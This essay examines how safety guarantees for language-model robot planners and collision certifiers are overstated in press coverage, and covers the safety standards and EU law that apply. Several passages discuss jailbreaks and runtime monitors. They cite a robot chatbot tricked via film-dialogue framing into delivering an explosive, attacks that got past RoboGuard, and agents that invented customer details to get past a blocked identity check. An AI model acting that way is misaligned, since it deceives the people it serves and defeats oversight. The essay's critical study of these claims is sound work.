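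Two outlets had already rewritten a longer version of Princeton's story in 2023. Electronic Specifier's *Teaching robots to be even smarter by asking questions* keeps the mention of a surgical robot. Labroots' *Teaching Robots to Ask for Help* leaves it out, but calls the work "A Breakthrough in Enhancing Safety and Efficiency" in its headline.

| Source | How it describes the result | Conditions it mentions |
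|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | "statistical guarantees on task completion" | New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, the person answers correctly, the text describes the objects correctly, and the robot's skills work |
| Princeton Engineering | The user sets "a target degree of success" | None |
| Electronic Specifier | The robot asks for help based on a "user-defined success rate" | None |
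| Labroots | The robot asks for enough help to reach "the level of success that the user wants" | None |

All three news stories omit both the word "guarantee" and the conditions, so none directly overstates the theorem. But the stories are about safety, whereas Ren and colleagues measured correct plans and completed tasks.

The change has some basis in the paper. The metal bowl in its opening example could start a fire in the microwave, so a robot that asks which bowl to use is presumably safer than one that guesses. Anirudha Majumdar, the paper's senior author, also told Princeton that robots which blindly follow a language model's plans could act unsafely. But Electronic Specifier and Labroots both tell readers the robot is safer and then retell the microwave example without mentioning that one bowl is metal, so the mistake it avoids looks harmless.

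The surgical robot is more misleading. It's true that the user chooses the error rate, but a reader could easily conclude that KnowNo would be fit for surgery if someone chose a small enough number. A small number requires a lot of data. With Ren and colleagues' 400 calibration scenarios and 99% confidence, the strictest useful cut-off is the highest score, and the coverage *c* that it guarantees satisfies

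*c*⁴⁰⁰ = 0.01, so *c* ≈ 0.989

With a target above 98.9%, the software would have to put every option in every set, and the robot would ask the surgeon about every step. Guaranteeing at most one error in 1,000 cases would require about 4,600 scenarios, each labeled with the correct action.

Even then, the bound would cover only the choice of action, and a surgical robot can choose the right action and still cut in the wrong place. Princeton Engineering's short version mentions the surgical robot but leaves out the toy food and the office kitchen that Ren and colleagues used, though it doesn't claim that anyone has tried KnowNo in surgery. Electronic Specifier mentions the toy food and the kitchen, so its readers get a much better idea of how far the work had got.

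### MIT's "100 percent accuracy"

MIT's press office had a stronger result to report and reported it better. Alexandre Amice, Peter Werner and Russ Tedrake developed a way to prove that a robot arm's planned movement won't hit anything. The method doesn't involve a language model, but a robot could use it to check movements proposed by any software.

Many programs check a movement by simulating it and testing for contact at intervals, so they can miss a collision between two tests. Suppose the gap in metres between a gripper and a shelf is (*t* − 1)² − 0.04, where *t* is the time in seconds. A program that tests only at 0 and 2 seconds finds a gap of 0.96 m both times and detects no collision. But the gap is negative from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, so the gripper hits the shelf.

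If the gap is (*t* − 1)² + 0.04 metres, it is never less than 4 cm, because a square can't be negative. Anyone can confirm this without simulating the movement. The MIT method extends this idea to whole arms. It looks for a flat surface that moves with the robot and keeps the robot on one side and the obstacle on the other. It then expresses the condition for separation as a sum of squares, so the proof covers every moment of the movement.

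The proof still depends on where the model places the shelf. If the real shelf is 5 cm closer, the gripper will hit it. Such errors matter more because the method can distinguish movements that differ by only millimetres. It may approve a movement that clears a plate by 2 mm, and if the camera is off by 1 cm, the robot could break the plate.

MIT AeroAstro's *Method rapidly verifies that a robot will avoid collisions*, a copy of a March 2024 MIT News story, says the technique can prove "with 100 percent accuracy" that a movement is free of collisions, "assuming the model of the robot and environment is itself accurate". The story repeats the condition further down, saying the certifier "is only as good as the model". It also reports that the researchers tested the method in simulation.

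This reports a conditional result well, with only eleven extra words. MIT AeroAstro is less careful in suggesting one use, home robots that care for frail patients, where a collision could injure someone. If a patient leans forward after the robot has checked its movement, the patient's position no longer matches the model.

The condition fared differently as other outlets passed the story on:

| Outlet | Wording | Is the condition there? |
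|---|---|---|
| MIT AeroAstro | "100 percent accuracy" | Yes, twice |
| Tech Briefs, a trade magazine | "100 percent accuracy" | Yes, in the same sentence |
| MIT MechE's copy of the story | "can ensure a robot will avoid collisions" | Not in this picture caption |
| Assembly, a trade magazine | "100 percent accuracy" | Not in the opening paragraphs |
| RobotShop's community forum | "100 percent accuracy" | Not in the summary above the link |
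| daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers | "100 percent accuracy" | Not in the summary |
| save.ch's *MIT eliminates risk of collision with robots* | "absolutely safe" | No |

Writers mostly drop the conditions in captions, openings and summaries, where they have little space. Forum readers who follow the link to MIT's story will find the condition there, but many will read only the summary.

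The Swiss security site save.ch goes much further. Its article is the clearest example here of a proof about a model being reported as a claim about physical safety. The headline says that MIT has eliminated the risk of collision. The article also describes food robots that work "together with humans", whereas MIT mentions only food-preparation robots in a commercial kitchen.

The most serious error is save.ch's misunderstanding of MIT's explanation. MIT says ordinary checks miss collisions in the seconds between two tests. The site instead reports that ordinary checks can't tell whether an obstacle will appear in the robot's path, and that the new method "constantly updates the course" for new obstacles. But the method checks a movement that other software has already planned. According to MIT AeroAstro, it is still too slow to run inside the loop that plans the movement.

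The proof would no longer apply if a cook stepped in front of the robot, because that kind of change makes the model inaccurate. Someone who runs a restaurant kitchen could still conclude from save.ch's article that the robot will steer around the cook.

### Penn's warning about guardrails

University press offices sometimes present robot safety as an unsolved problem. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), published by the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, GRASP Lab, covers a *Science Robotics* paper in which Zachary Ravichandran, Alexander Robey and their co-authors argue for stronger safeguards. Ravichandran and Robey are also the first two authors on the RoboGuard paper.

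In the Penn story, co-author Hamed Hassani says, "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". This doesn't contradict RoboGuard's theorem, because he is talking about people getting hurt and the theorem concerns only formulas. George Pappas, the senior author, illustrates the difference with hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Both actions satisfy a specification that only requires the robot to pour when someone asks.

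The researchers recommend clearer written rules for the AI system, safety checks at several stages so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole robot, and training data that teaches the system when an action is dangerous. Neither the researchers nor the press office promises that these measures would make a robot safe, so there is no guarantee whose conditions a journalist could leave out.

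The story could still make a robot sound more dangerous than the evidence shows. According to GRASP Lab, researchers got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. The story doesn't make clear whether the device was real or this was a controlled test, so a reader may think that a robot has already delivered a bomb. Omitting these details can mislead readers in the opposite direction from omitting a theorem's conditions, which can make a robot sound safer.

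### Summary sites and the researchers' own words

One summary site credits a method for controlling language-model agents with "formal guarantees of safety and efficiency". *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), the paper that presents the method, makes similar claims, so the strong wording did not originate with the site.

In LogicGuard, one language model chooses actions, and a second reads the records of completed runs and writes new LTL rules, which a runtime monitor enforces. One of the rules stops a player in the video game Minecraft from making a second wooden pickaxe:

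G (has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

This rule saves time and is unrelated to harm. Experts write the rules that LogicGuard treats as safety constraints, such as rules against collisions, while the second model writes rules to make the agent more efficient.

Gokhale and colleagues write that such rules provide "strong safety guarantees". In the first version of the paper, they conclude that the rules guarantee "shielding of the LLM from unsafe or inefficient behavior". The site therefore added little, but its readers don't get the explanation of what these words refer to.

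As with the Safety Chip, the guarantee covers only obedience to the current rules. The researchers warn that overly strict rules may leave the agent stuck. If the agent keeps trying to break a rule, the software removes that rule after a fixed number of attempts. This is a sensible way to get rid of a bad rule, but the agent is then no longer guaranteed to follow it.

The Minecraft results also show that "safety" may have little to do with danger. Gokhale and colleagues use the term to cover invalid or failed actions, such as trying to mine iron without the right tool, which doesn't put the player in danger. The rules were still useful. They reduced one planner's share of failed actions from 23% to 4.5%. They also helped a second planner reach a diamond in all five runs, when it had failed in all five without them.

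The researchers also tested LogicGuard on 100 simulated household tasks, where it increased the completion rate by 25%. Someone who reads only about "formal guarantees of safety" could easily imagine a household robot that can't injure anyone. The overstatement starts with the researchers' wording, and the summary makes it worse by separating that wording from the tests.

PromptLayer, which sells tools for managing prompts, describes a different safety system on its website, in which a version of GPT-4 checks the code that another language model has written for a simulated drone and blocks commands it classifies as unsafe. The researchers trained this version on examples of safe and unsafe commands and gave it a database of drone regulations.

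PromptLayer then imagines self-driving cars, household robots and robotic surgeons that operate "within a secure framework of verified actions". By its own description, GPT-4 does the verifying, so "verified" means only that GPT-4 did not reject the action. The system does not check actions with an automaton or a proof, and GPT-4 can make mistakes. PromptLayer acknowledges that unpredictable surroundings remain a challenge. It also has a commercial reason to make checks by language models sound reliable, since it tells readers on the same page that they can use its tools to check a model's output for safety.

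### Where exaggeration enters, and what readers make of it

In the MIT case, the exaggeration came after the press office had done its work. Research on health news suggests that it often starts earlier. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities. They compared each release with the original paper and with the news coverage, 668 stories in total, and looked for claims that went further than the paper:

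| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

A study in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found that news stories about health research were much more likely to contain exaggerated claims when the press release did. This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, because journalists may have exaggerated some of those findings anyway. The study covered only health research, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how often robotics stories mislead.

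The last row is the closest comparison to robotics, because a journalist who applies a result from mice to patients makes much the same mistake as one who applies a proof about a simulated arm to a busy kitchen. But the study's three categories don't cover omitted conditions, which were much of what went wrong in the reporting of KnowNo. Princeton's press office left out the paper's conditions, though it didn't make a stronger claim than the paper about how often the robot succeeds.

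Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. If that holds for robotics, a press office probably loses little coverage by printing a condition next to the claim, as MIT did.

Even an accurate article can mislead readers if a technology's name overstates what it can do. The best evidence comes from research on driver-assistance systems in cars. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. The survey asked roughly 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do while using these systems. The drivers heard only the systems' names, without the manufacturers or any description.

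Among respondents, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names, including Cadillac's "Super Cruise". Yet Super Cruise was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving. So a name alone can mislead people about what a machine can safely do.

"Provably safe" might have a similar effect, perhaps a stronger one, because it contains the word "safe". But the comparison with "Autopilot" is limited because many drivers had already heard that brand name in advertisements and news reports, whereas few people have heard of a "provably safe" robot. The survey also measured people's beliefs rather than their driving, and owners who have read the manual may drive differently.

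Neither study asked people what they understand by a "verified" or "provably safe" robot. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group MIT's sentence with its eleven-word condition and another group the same sentence without it, then asking both whether the robot could hit someone who walked into its path. If both groups gave the same answers, printing the condition would not be enough, and press offices would have to explain what happens when the model is wrong.

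## "Certified" robots: what standards and buyers require

In a research paper, "certified" usually means that a robot's movements come with a certificate, a mathematical object that can be checked to prove a stated property of a model. MIT's method for robot arms produces such certificates. Anyone can check the sum of squares and conclude that the arm misses the shelf, provided the shelf's position in the model is correct. A buyer may instead take "certified" to mean that somebody has inspected the robot. Certification is a formal finding, usually by an independent body, that a product or system meets a published standard. An inspector certifying the same arm would look at its brakes, wiring and instruction manual, and probably wouldn't check the mathematics.

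A robot arm can have a mathematical certificate for a movement without being certified to a safety standard, and vice versa. The movement certificate can be valid even if the brakes are faulty, and an arm certified to a standard can work in a factory for twenty years without anyone proving a theorem about it. A mathematical certificate can also cover only part of a network's input space, as when Corsi and colleagues' program certified 78.9% of it for FEARL's small network, whereas an inspector certifies a robot as a whole.

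### From a hazard to a safety function

Four standards matter most for robots. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and ISO 13849 covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its first part is mainly for the manufacturer, and its second is for the integrator, the company that installs the robot with a gripper, a conveyor and perhaps a fence. ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots, which include mobile servants, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. By June 2026, its replacement, which covers service robots in homes and businesses, was in ISO's approval phase.

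Suppose an integrator installs an arm that passes metal brackets to a worker at a bench. The work goes roughly like this:

1. **Hazard analysis.** The integrator lists the ways in which the arm could hurt somebody, such as trapping a hand against the bench, and estimates how likely and how severe each injury is.
2. **Safety function.** If a better design can't remove a risk, the integrator specifies what the control system must do about it, such as stopping the arm before a person can reach it.
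3. **Required level.** The standard or a risk assessment determines how reliable this function must be.
4. **Evidence.** The integrator collects failure data for the sensor, controller and brakes, documents the development of the software, and measures stopping times and contact forces.
5. **Assessment.** Someone checks the evidence and tests the finished installation. Depending on the machine and the law, this can be the manufacturer or an independent body.

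The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, published by ISO (2025), has separate clauses on risk assessment and on verification and validation, as well as detailed requirements for safety functions. The required level is called a performance level (PL, from a to e) in ISO 13849 and a safety integrity level (SIL, from 1 to 4) in IEC 61508. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels in ISO 10218-2. The last column adds the failure rates that the levels permit:

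| Safety function | What it must do | Default level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous functions | PL c or SIL 1 | Below 3 × 10⁻⁶ (PL c) or 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d or SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| Reduced speed | Keep the speed at or below a set limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ |

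A failure is dangerous if it prevents a safety function from working when someone needs it, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, the contacts of a relay may weld together, so that a stop signal no longer cuts the power to the motors.

The previous edition of ISO 10218 required PL d and category 3 for safety functions in general. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the function, so designers usually build two channels that can each stop the robot. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, the new edition also accepts SIL 2 if the system tolerates one hardware fault or has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Integrators who depart from a default level must carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard are now a separate class and usually need only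 PL b.

If the robot arm may touch the worker, ISO 10218-2 also limits force and pressure. IBF Solutions explains that the standard distinguishes between clamping the worker's hand and only pushing the worker's upper arm, because the worker can move the upper arm away.

A temporal formula could enter this process at the second step, as part of the description of a safety function. The Safety Chip experiments start at that step with rules written by experts, and no hazard analysis is reported. The experiments stop well short of the fourth step, because Yang and colleagues assume that the robot has no mechanical failures.

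An integrator could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the language model out of the safety function. A conventional laser scanner and safety controller would stop the arm when a person came near, whatever the planner proposed. This is probably the easiest way to put a language-model planner in a factory today. It works less well in a home, where the robot may have to get close to someone to hand them a drink, and the drink itself can be dangerous.

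### Failures per trial and failures per hour

Papers on language-model planners report failures per trial, task or plan. For a safety function that has to act often or continuously, IEC 61508 instead uses dangerous failures per hour. Safety integrity level (SIL) 2 covers rates from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ per hour, or roughly one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation.

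To convert one into the other, you need to know how often the robot meets the situation in question. Take the 2.3% of prepared attacks that got past RoboGuard in simulation. Assume that RoboGuard has to act once for each harmful request, that every miss counts as a dangerous failure, and that real users' requests get through at the same rate. Then

failures per hour = harmful requests per hour × 0.023

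| Harmful requests | Failures per hour | Compared with the SIL 2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 23,000 times too high |
| One a week | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | About 140 times too high |
| One in three years | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Below the limit |

The software is the same in all three rows, and it seems to qualify in the last one only because almost nobody attacks the robot. IEC 61508 wouldn't allow that calculation. For a function needed no more than once a year, the standard uses the average probability that the function fails when needed. SIL 2 requires that probability to be below 1%, so 2.3% would fall in the range for SIL 1.

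IEC 61508 doesn't let engineers average the 2.3% into the hardware failure rate in a robot's safety file, even if the robot rarely receives a harmful request. The standard's failure probabilities describe hardware that breaks at random, such as a relay that may work for ten years before its contacts weld together. If GPT-4o doesn't recognise a hammer as a possible weapon, the error is there on the first day and will probably recur whenever the same hammer appears. IEC 61508 classifies such errors as systematic and deals with them mainly through requirements for how engineers specify, write and test the software.

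How much a second channel helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. If two relays fail independently and each has a 1% chance of being broken, the chance that both are broken is 0.01%. Two copies of GPT-4o with the same prompt would often miss the same hazard, such as a hammer, so the second copy might add very little.

The 2.3% also covers only the decision about a request, while the rate for a safety function includes the sensor that detects the person, the computer, the wiring and the parts that stop the robot.

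A company that tested the whole robot would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Running day and night, one robot would take about 342 years and 1,000 robots about four months. If the company then replaced the language model with a newer one, it could no longer rely on those hours. Engineers avoid such tests for hardware by calculating the failure rate from data on the components, but nobody has comparable data for the judgements of a language model.

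### "ISO 61508" and the Safety Chip

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues call verifiable safe operation essential for meeting "worldwide standards such as ISO 61508", by which they mean IEC 61508. They describe it as a standard for deploying robots in factories, but it covers electronic safety systems in general. Their reference list gives its correct title.

In their introduction, Yang and colleagues write that their approach offers a way for the expression of the constraints to meet the standard in principle, but that actually meeting it is beyond the scope of their work. This modest claim has some merit. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, among other techniques, for safety software because a precise specification helps engineers find errors. They also cite earlier work that used a variant of LTL to monitor programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run much factory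 equipment. An expert-checked formula could be useful evidence for the software part of a safety file.

Later in the paper, they write that the expert needs to know the formal language "in order to meet the strict safety standards" of IEC 61508. The expert only confirms that "never pick up phone" has the right formula. To meet the standard, someone else would have to show that the rule reduces a risk, that the robot can tell when it is holding a phone, and that the computer running the monitor is reliable enough. A reader could easily mistake the expert's approval for most of what the standard requires.

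In a later paper, *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the Safety Chip as checking whether plans satisfy formal safety standards, "compatible with ISO 61508". They don't mention that meeting the standard was beyond the original paper's scope. They also repeat the wrong name for the standard and present something that might be possible in principle as a property of the system.

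### An "ISO-compliant" safety agent

Huang and colleagues also use a standard to describe their own system, which watches a workspace through a camera and stops the robot when someone comes too close. Their wording changes in the course of the paper:

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | "ISO-Compliant" |
| Abstract | A "path toward ISO 13849 Category 3 and PL d" |
| Results | The system "consistently satisfies ISO 13849 Category 3 requirements" |
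| Conclusion | An architecture "inspired by ISO 13849-1 requirements", "rather than claiming full certification" |

The conclusion is the most accurate of these. However, its last sentence goes back to "ISO-compliant safety agents".

The language model does its work before the robot starts. The researchers prompt it to act as a senior functional safety expert, interpret ISO 13849 and identify the quantities needed for a safety rule, which engineers then have to verify. During operation, ordinary software applies the rule, so the language model can't suddenly change its mind about what is safe. This is a sensible way to use one. The rule is

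*d* ≥ *vT* + 1.5*b*

where *d* is the distance between the person and the robot, *v* the highest speed at which they can approach each other, *T* the time the system takes to capture an image and reach a decision, and *b* the robot's braking distance. If the distance is too small, the robot stops.

The rule leaves out how far the person walks while the robot is braking. Take the robot from the earlier braking example, which moves at 1 m/s and slows by 2 m/s every second. It needs 0.5 s and 0.25 m to stop. Suppose a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, so that *v* is 2.6 m/s, and that *T* is 0.058 s, the longest time in the tests. The required distance is

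2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15 + 0.375 ≈ 0.53 m

But the person covers another 0.80 m while the robot brakes, so the distance should be 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.20 m. If the robot starts to react at 0.53 m, it is still moving at about 0.7 m/s when it reaches the person. The system slows the robot in a warning zone farther out, which would weaken the impact, but the rule itself doesn't prevent contact with someone who keeps walking.

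The mistake also shows how easy it is to cite the wrong standard. ISO 13849 deals with how reliably a control system performs a safety function, and engineers get the necessary distance from other standards, such as ISO/TS 15066, now part of ISO 10218-2. The ISO/TS 15066 method for monitoring speed and separation does account for the person's movement while the robot brakes.

The reliability evidence is incomplete too. Huang and colleagues use two small computers that both process the camera images and monitor each other. This follows the idea behind category 3, because the second computer can still stop the robot if the first breaks. In tests with deliberate faults, the system detected a hung processor in 2 ms and a voltage drop in 38 ms. It took 2.01 s to detect a sensor fault, because the researchers had set a 2 s delay to avoid false alarms. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in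 that time, so safety during the delay depends heavily on the second computer still having a working camera image.

They don't report a rate of dangerous failures per hour, which PL d requires. They measured the response time over 10,000 cycles, or about six minutes of operation if the cycles ran one after another. The longest time they observed isn't a proven maximum, though the software is designed to trigger an emergency stop when a cycle exceeds its time limit.

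They also don't report how often the detector misses a person. The two computers presumably run the same detector, so both could miss the same half-hidden worker without any hardware failing, and the robot would keep moving. They do measure accuracy for two other functions, which recognise unusual objects and unusual behaviour. The averages were 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and one dataset gave 0.45. These functions ran on a workstation and were not yet part of the robot's safety loop.

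*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a safety shield for robot arms. Its proof requires a state in which the arm can always remain safely. The shield uses a full stop as that state, following the rules on speed and separation monitoring in a draft of ISO 10218-2. It treats a movement as safe if the space the arm could occupy doesn't overlap the space the person's body could occupy, so the calculation includes the person's movement. An integrator could use such a proof to justify the stopping distance, but would still have to show that the sensors and brakes are reliable enough.

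### What EU law asks of safety functions that learn

Being "ISO-compliant" can have legal consequences in the European Union. The EU publishes references to certain standards, called harmonised standards, and authorities presume that a machine that follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. According to IBF Solutions, both parts of ISO 10218:2025 became harmonised on 7 September 2026 under the Machinery Directive, the current law.

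The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces that Directive on 20 January 2027 with no transition period (Gowling WLG, *UK Machinery Legislation*, 2026). Manufacturers who plan to sell a robot after that date therefore need to check which standards have the same status under the Regulation.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, so a robot may legally be sold without independent certification. For certain high-risk products, the Regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised for the task. Baker McKenzie (2025) lists two new categories of such products: safety components that perform their safety function through machine learning and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", and machinery with such systems built in.

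Gowling WLG takes this to mean that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs a notified body. On that reading, Huang and colleagues' camera system would need one, because a neural network detects the person the robot must not hit. A manufacturer might object that a network is not "self-evolving" if its training ended before the sale. The wording gives that objection some support, but a company would be unwise to rely on it without first asking a notified body.

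The Regulation also has requirements for how such machines behave:

- The machine must stay within defined limits however its behaviour develops, according to Gowling WLG.
- The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. IBF Solutions quotes this requirement from Annex III.
- The machine must record its safety-relevant decisions, and people must remain able to intervene, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports.

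Proofs could help with the requirement about limits. A barrier function, or a small verified network like FEARL's, can restrict a robot's actions whatever the learned part of the system outputs. The manufacturer would still have to show that the limits are right and that the sensors can detect when the robot reaches them.

The rules specific to AI will take longer. The EU's AI Act would have applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed this. The stated reason was that the two laws might overlap, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The European Commission now has to add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

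Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that this temporarily leaves safety functions in machinery without equivalent AI rules, such as those on data governance. The criticism is fair, but the gap is limited because the Machinery Regulation's own requirements still apply from January 2027, including the compulsory assessment of self-evolving safety functions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

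The amending law also clarifies when AI counts as a safety component under the AI Act. According to Mondaq, a system counts if its failure could endanger health and safety, but not if it's used only for convenience or efficiency. A planner that chooses which bracket to fetch could fit either description. If a separate scanner stops the arm near people, a bad choice may only waste time. If the planner also decides whether it's safe to hand over a sharp bracket, its mistakes could injure the worker.

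### VIPER and the word "proof"

A dispute over a British microprocessor shows what can happen when a company buys technology relying on a proof. In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a chip called VIPER for uses in which a fault could kill people. Its promoters advertised a mathematical proof that the chip met its specification.

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did much of the work on the proof, using a program that checks every logical step. Her proofs related the specification to more detailed descriptions of the design but didn't reach the individual logic gates. In 1989 she warned publicly that nobody can prove a physical chip correct. A proof can only relate one description to another, so it can't establish that the specification expresses what the designers wanted or that the manufactured chip behaves as described.

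Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER technology from the Ministry, sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of a proof was a misrepresentation. The Ministry contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge decided how much a seller must have proved before telling a customer that a chip has a proof.

As a technology company, Charter was better placed to ask about the proof than a nursing home buying a robot would be. The dispute was over whether the promised proof existed, so it was narrower than a complaint about physical safety and didn't depend on VIPER having failed or hurt anyone. A robot seller could face the same complaint if it advertised a "provably safe" planner but had only a count of successful trials. If the proof existed but covered only the action list, the dispute would be about what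 a buyer could reasonably take "safe" to mean.

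## What reviewers and surveys object to, and how to state a claim exactly

Peer reviewers read a paper before buyers and journalists do, so they are the first outsiders who can ask for a missing condition. The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), where KnowNo appeared in 2023, publishes the reviews and rebuttals of accepted papers but keeps rejected papers private, according to its *Instruction for Reviewers*. The public therefore can't see when reviewers reject a paper for overstating a guarantee.

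### What changed between versions

Comparing a paper's wording before and after review shows which claims were kept through review. Ren and colleagues posted KnowNo as a preprint in July 2023, while it was under review. The conference abstract adds two commas to the sentence that introduces KnowNo and omits the words "which is". Both versions promise "statistical guarantees on task completion", and neither mentions that the person has to answer correctly or that the robot's skills have to work. Reviewers may have asked about these conditions and decided that the explanation in the body was enough.

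Gokhale and colleagues changed more in the second version of LogicGuard. They dropped the word "Safe" from the title, which suits the paper better because they say they use LTL to specify performance rules, whereas earlier work used it for safety. But they still write that LTL constraints provide "strong safety guarantees". In their formal problem statement, the agent only has to satisfy the safety constraints "with high probability", and they don't say how high. A reviewer could fairly ask whether they are claiming a guarantee or a high probability.

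The theorem in their method section doesn't settle this, because it is about how many rules the second language model can learn. It states that a record of *N* steps yields at most *N* distinct rules if every state has to keep at least one permitted action, which isn't quite right. Suppose a one-step record shows a player with both wood and a pickaxe. The model could write one rule against crafting a pickaxe when the player has wood, and another against crafting one when the player already has a pickaxe. Both rules apply in the recorded state and leave the player other actions, so one step has produced two rules. The mistake doesn't endanger anyone, but a reader who sees a theorem and the word "guarantee" in the same paper may assume that the theorem proves the guarantee.

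It isn't clear whether reviewers influenced LogicGuard's new title. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of checks on language-model agents, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) could not confirm from public sources whether the LogicGuard submission was formally published.

The paper on S-ATLAS, the planner for robot teams, circulates under two titles. Wang and colleagues call the planning "Probabilistically Correct" in one and "Safe" in the other, *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction* (2024). Both abstracts describe the same planner, which can achieve "user-defined mission success rates". "Probabilistically correct" is the better description, because the bound counts all wrong plans equally, whether or not they are dangerous.

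These three papers and RoboGuard, whose abstract became slightly more cautious between versions, are too few to show what reviewers generally ask for.

### A clean verdict on the wrong formula

The survey's main objection is that the formula used to specify safety may be wrong. A checker is sound if it never accepts a plan that violates the formula. If the formula is wrong, a sound checker can still approve a dangerous plan, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance. False assurance can be worse than having no check, because people may watch a robot less closely once they believe its plan has been verified.

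They cite figures from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a language model has to describe a planning problem in PDDL. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but the description had the right meaning in only 24.8%. So in about 71 of every 100 cases, GPT-4o wrote a description that a planning program could read but that described the wrong problem. The best model with extra training got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases.

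These percentages don't apply to household rules in LTL, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a description of a whole planning problem contains many more details than "never pick up phone". For translation into temporal logic, the survey gives a range from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the software resolves ambiguous wording. ConformalNL2LTL did better on familiar instructions. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact rate, because the checker doesn't warn a user whose formula is wrong.

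Dantas and colleagues also object that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its task safely. In one study of software agents doing customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor stopped an agent at an identity check, the agent often made up a customer's details and tried again. The study used two fairly small models, and nobody has repeated it.

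Other results suggest that how useful an agent remains under a monitor depends a lot on what happens after the monitor blocks an action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes software that makes the model choose a permitted action instead of only refusing a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the agent's task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The Safety Chip, which explains each block to the planner, also let robots finish nearly all their tasks.

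A monitor like the Safety Chip's enforces the coffee rule for the whole run, so Dantas and colleagues overgeneralize when they write in their survey that guarantees from runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. Their criticism does apply to finishing the task, because a permitted action can leave the robot where every useful next step would break a rule.

In the survey, Dantas and colleagues use "verification" for model checking and theorem proving, but also for asking another language model whether a plan looks right. In one study of the last kind, the judging model had a recall of up to 90%, so it missed at least a tenth of what it was supposed to find. Dantas and colleagues warn that such methods lack a guarantee of soundness. Someone who reads only that a plan is "verified" can't tell whether a program searched every possible run or a language model judged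 that the plan looked right.

### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. It has four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. They start each claim at High and lower it by one level for each of four problems that applies:

- **Study limitations:** the researchers released no code, tested only one family of models, or didn't report how much the results vary.
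- **Inconsistency:** independent studies disagree.
- **Indirectness:** the tests were simulated or narrow and differ a lot from real use.
- **Imprecision:** there is only one study, it has too few tasks, or it reports no confidence interval.

Two claims reach Moderate, seven are Very Low, and none is High. The table shows both Moderate claims and two of the others:

| Claim | Problems | Rating |
|---|---|---|
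| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | Imprecision | Moderate |
| Over 90% of the LTL formulas that language models write are well formed | Inconsistency | Moderate |
| Runtime enforcement achieves 100% compliance in closed settings | Limitations, indirectness, imprecision | Very Low |
| Enforcement leaves few tasks completed both safely and correctly | Limitations, indirectness, imprecision | Very Low |

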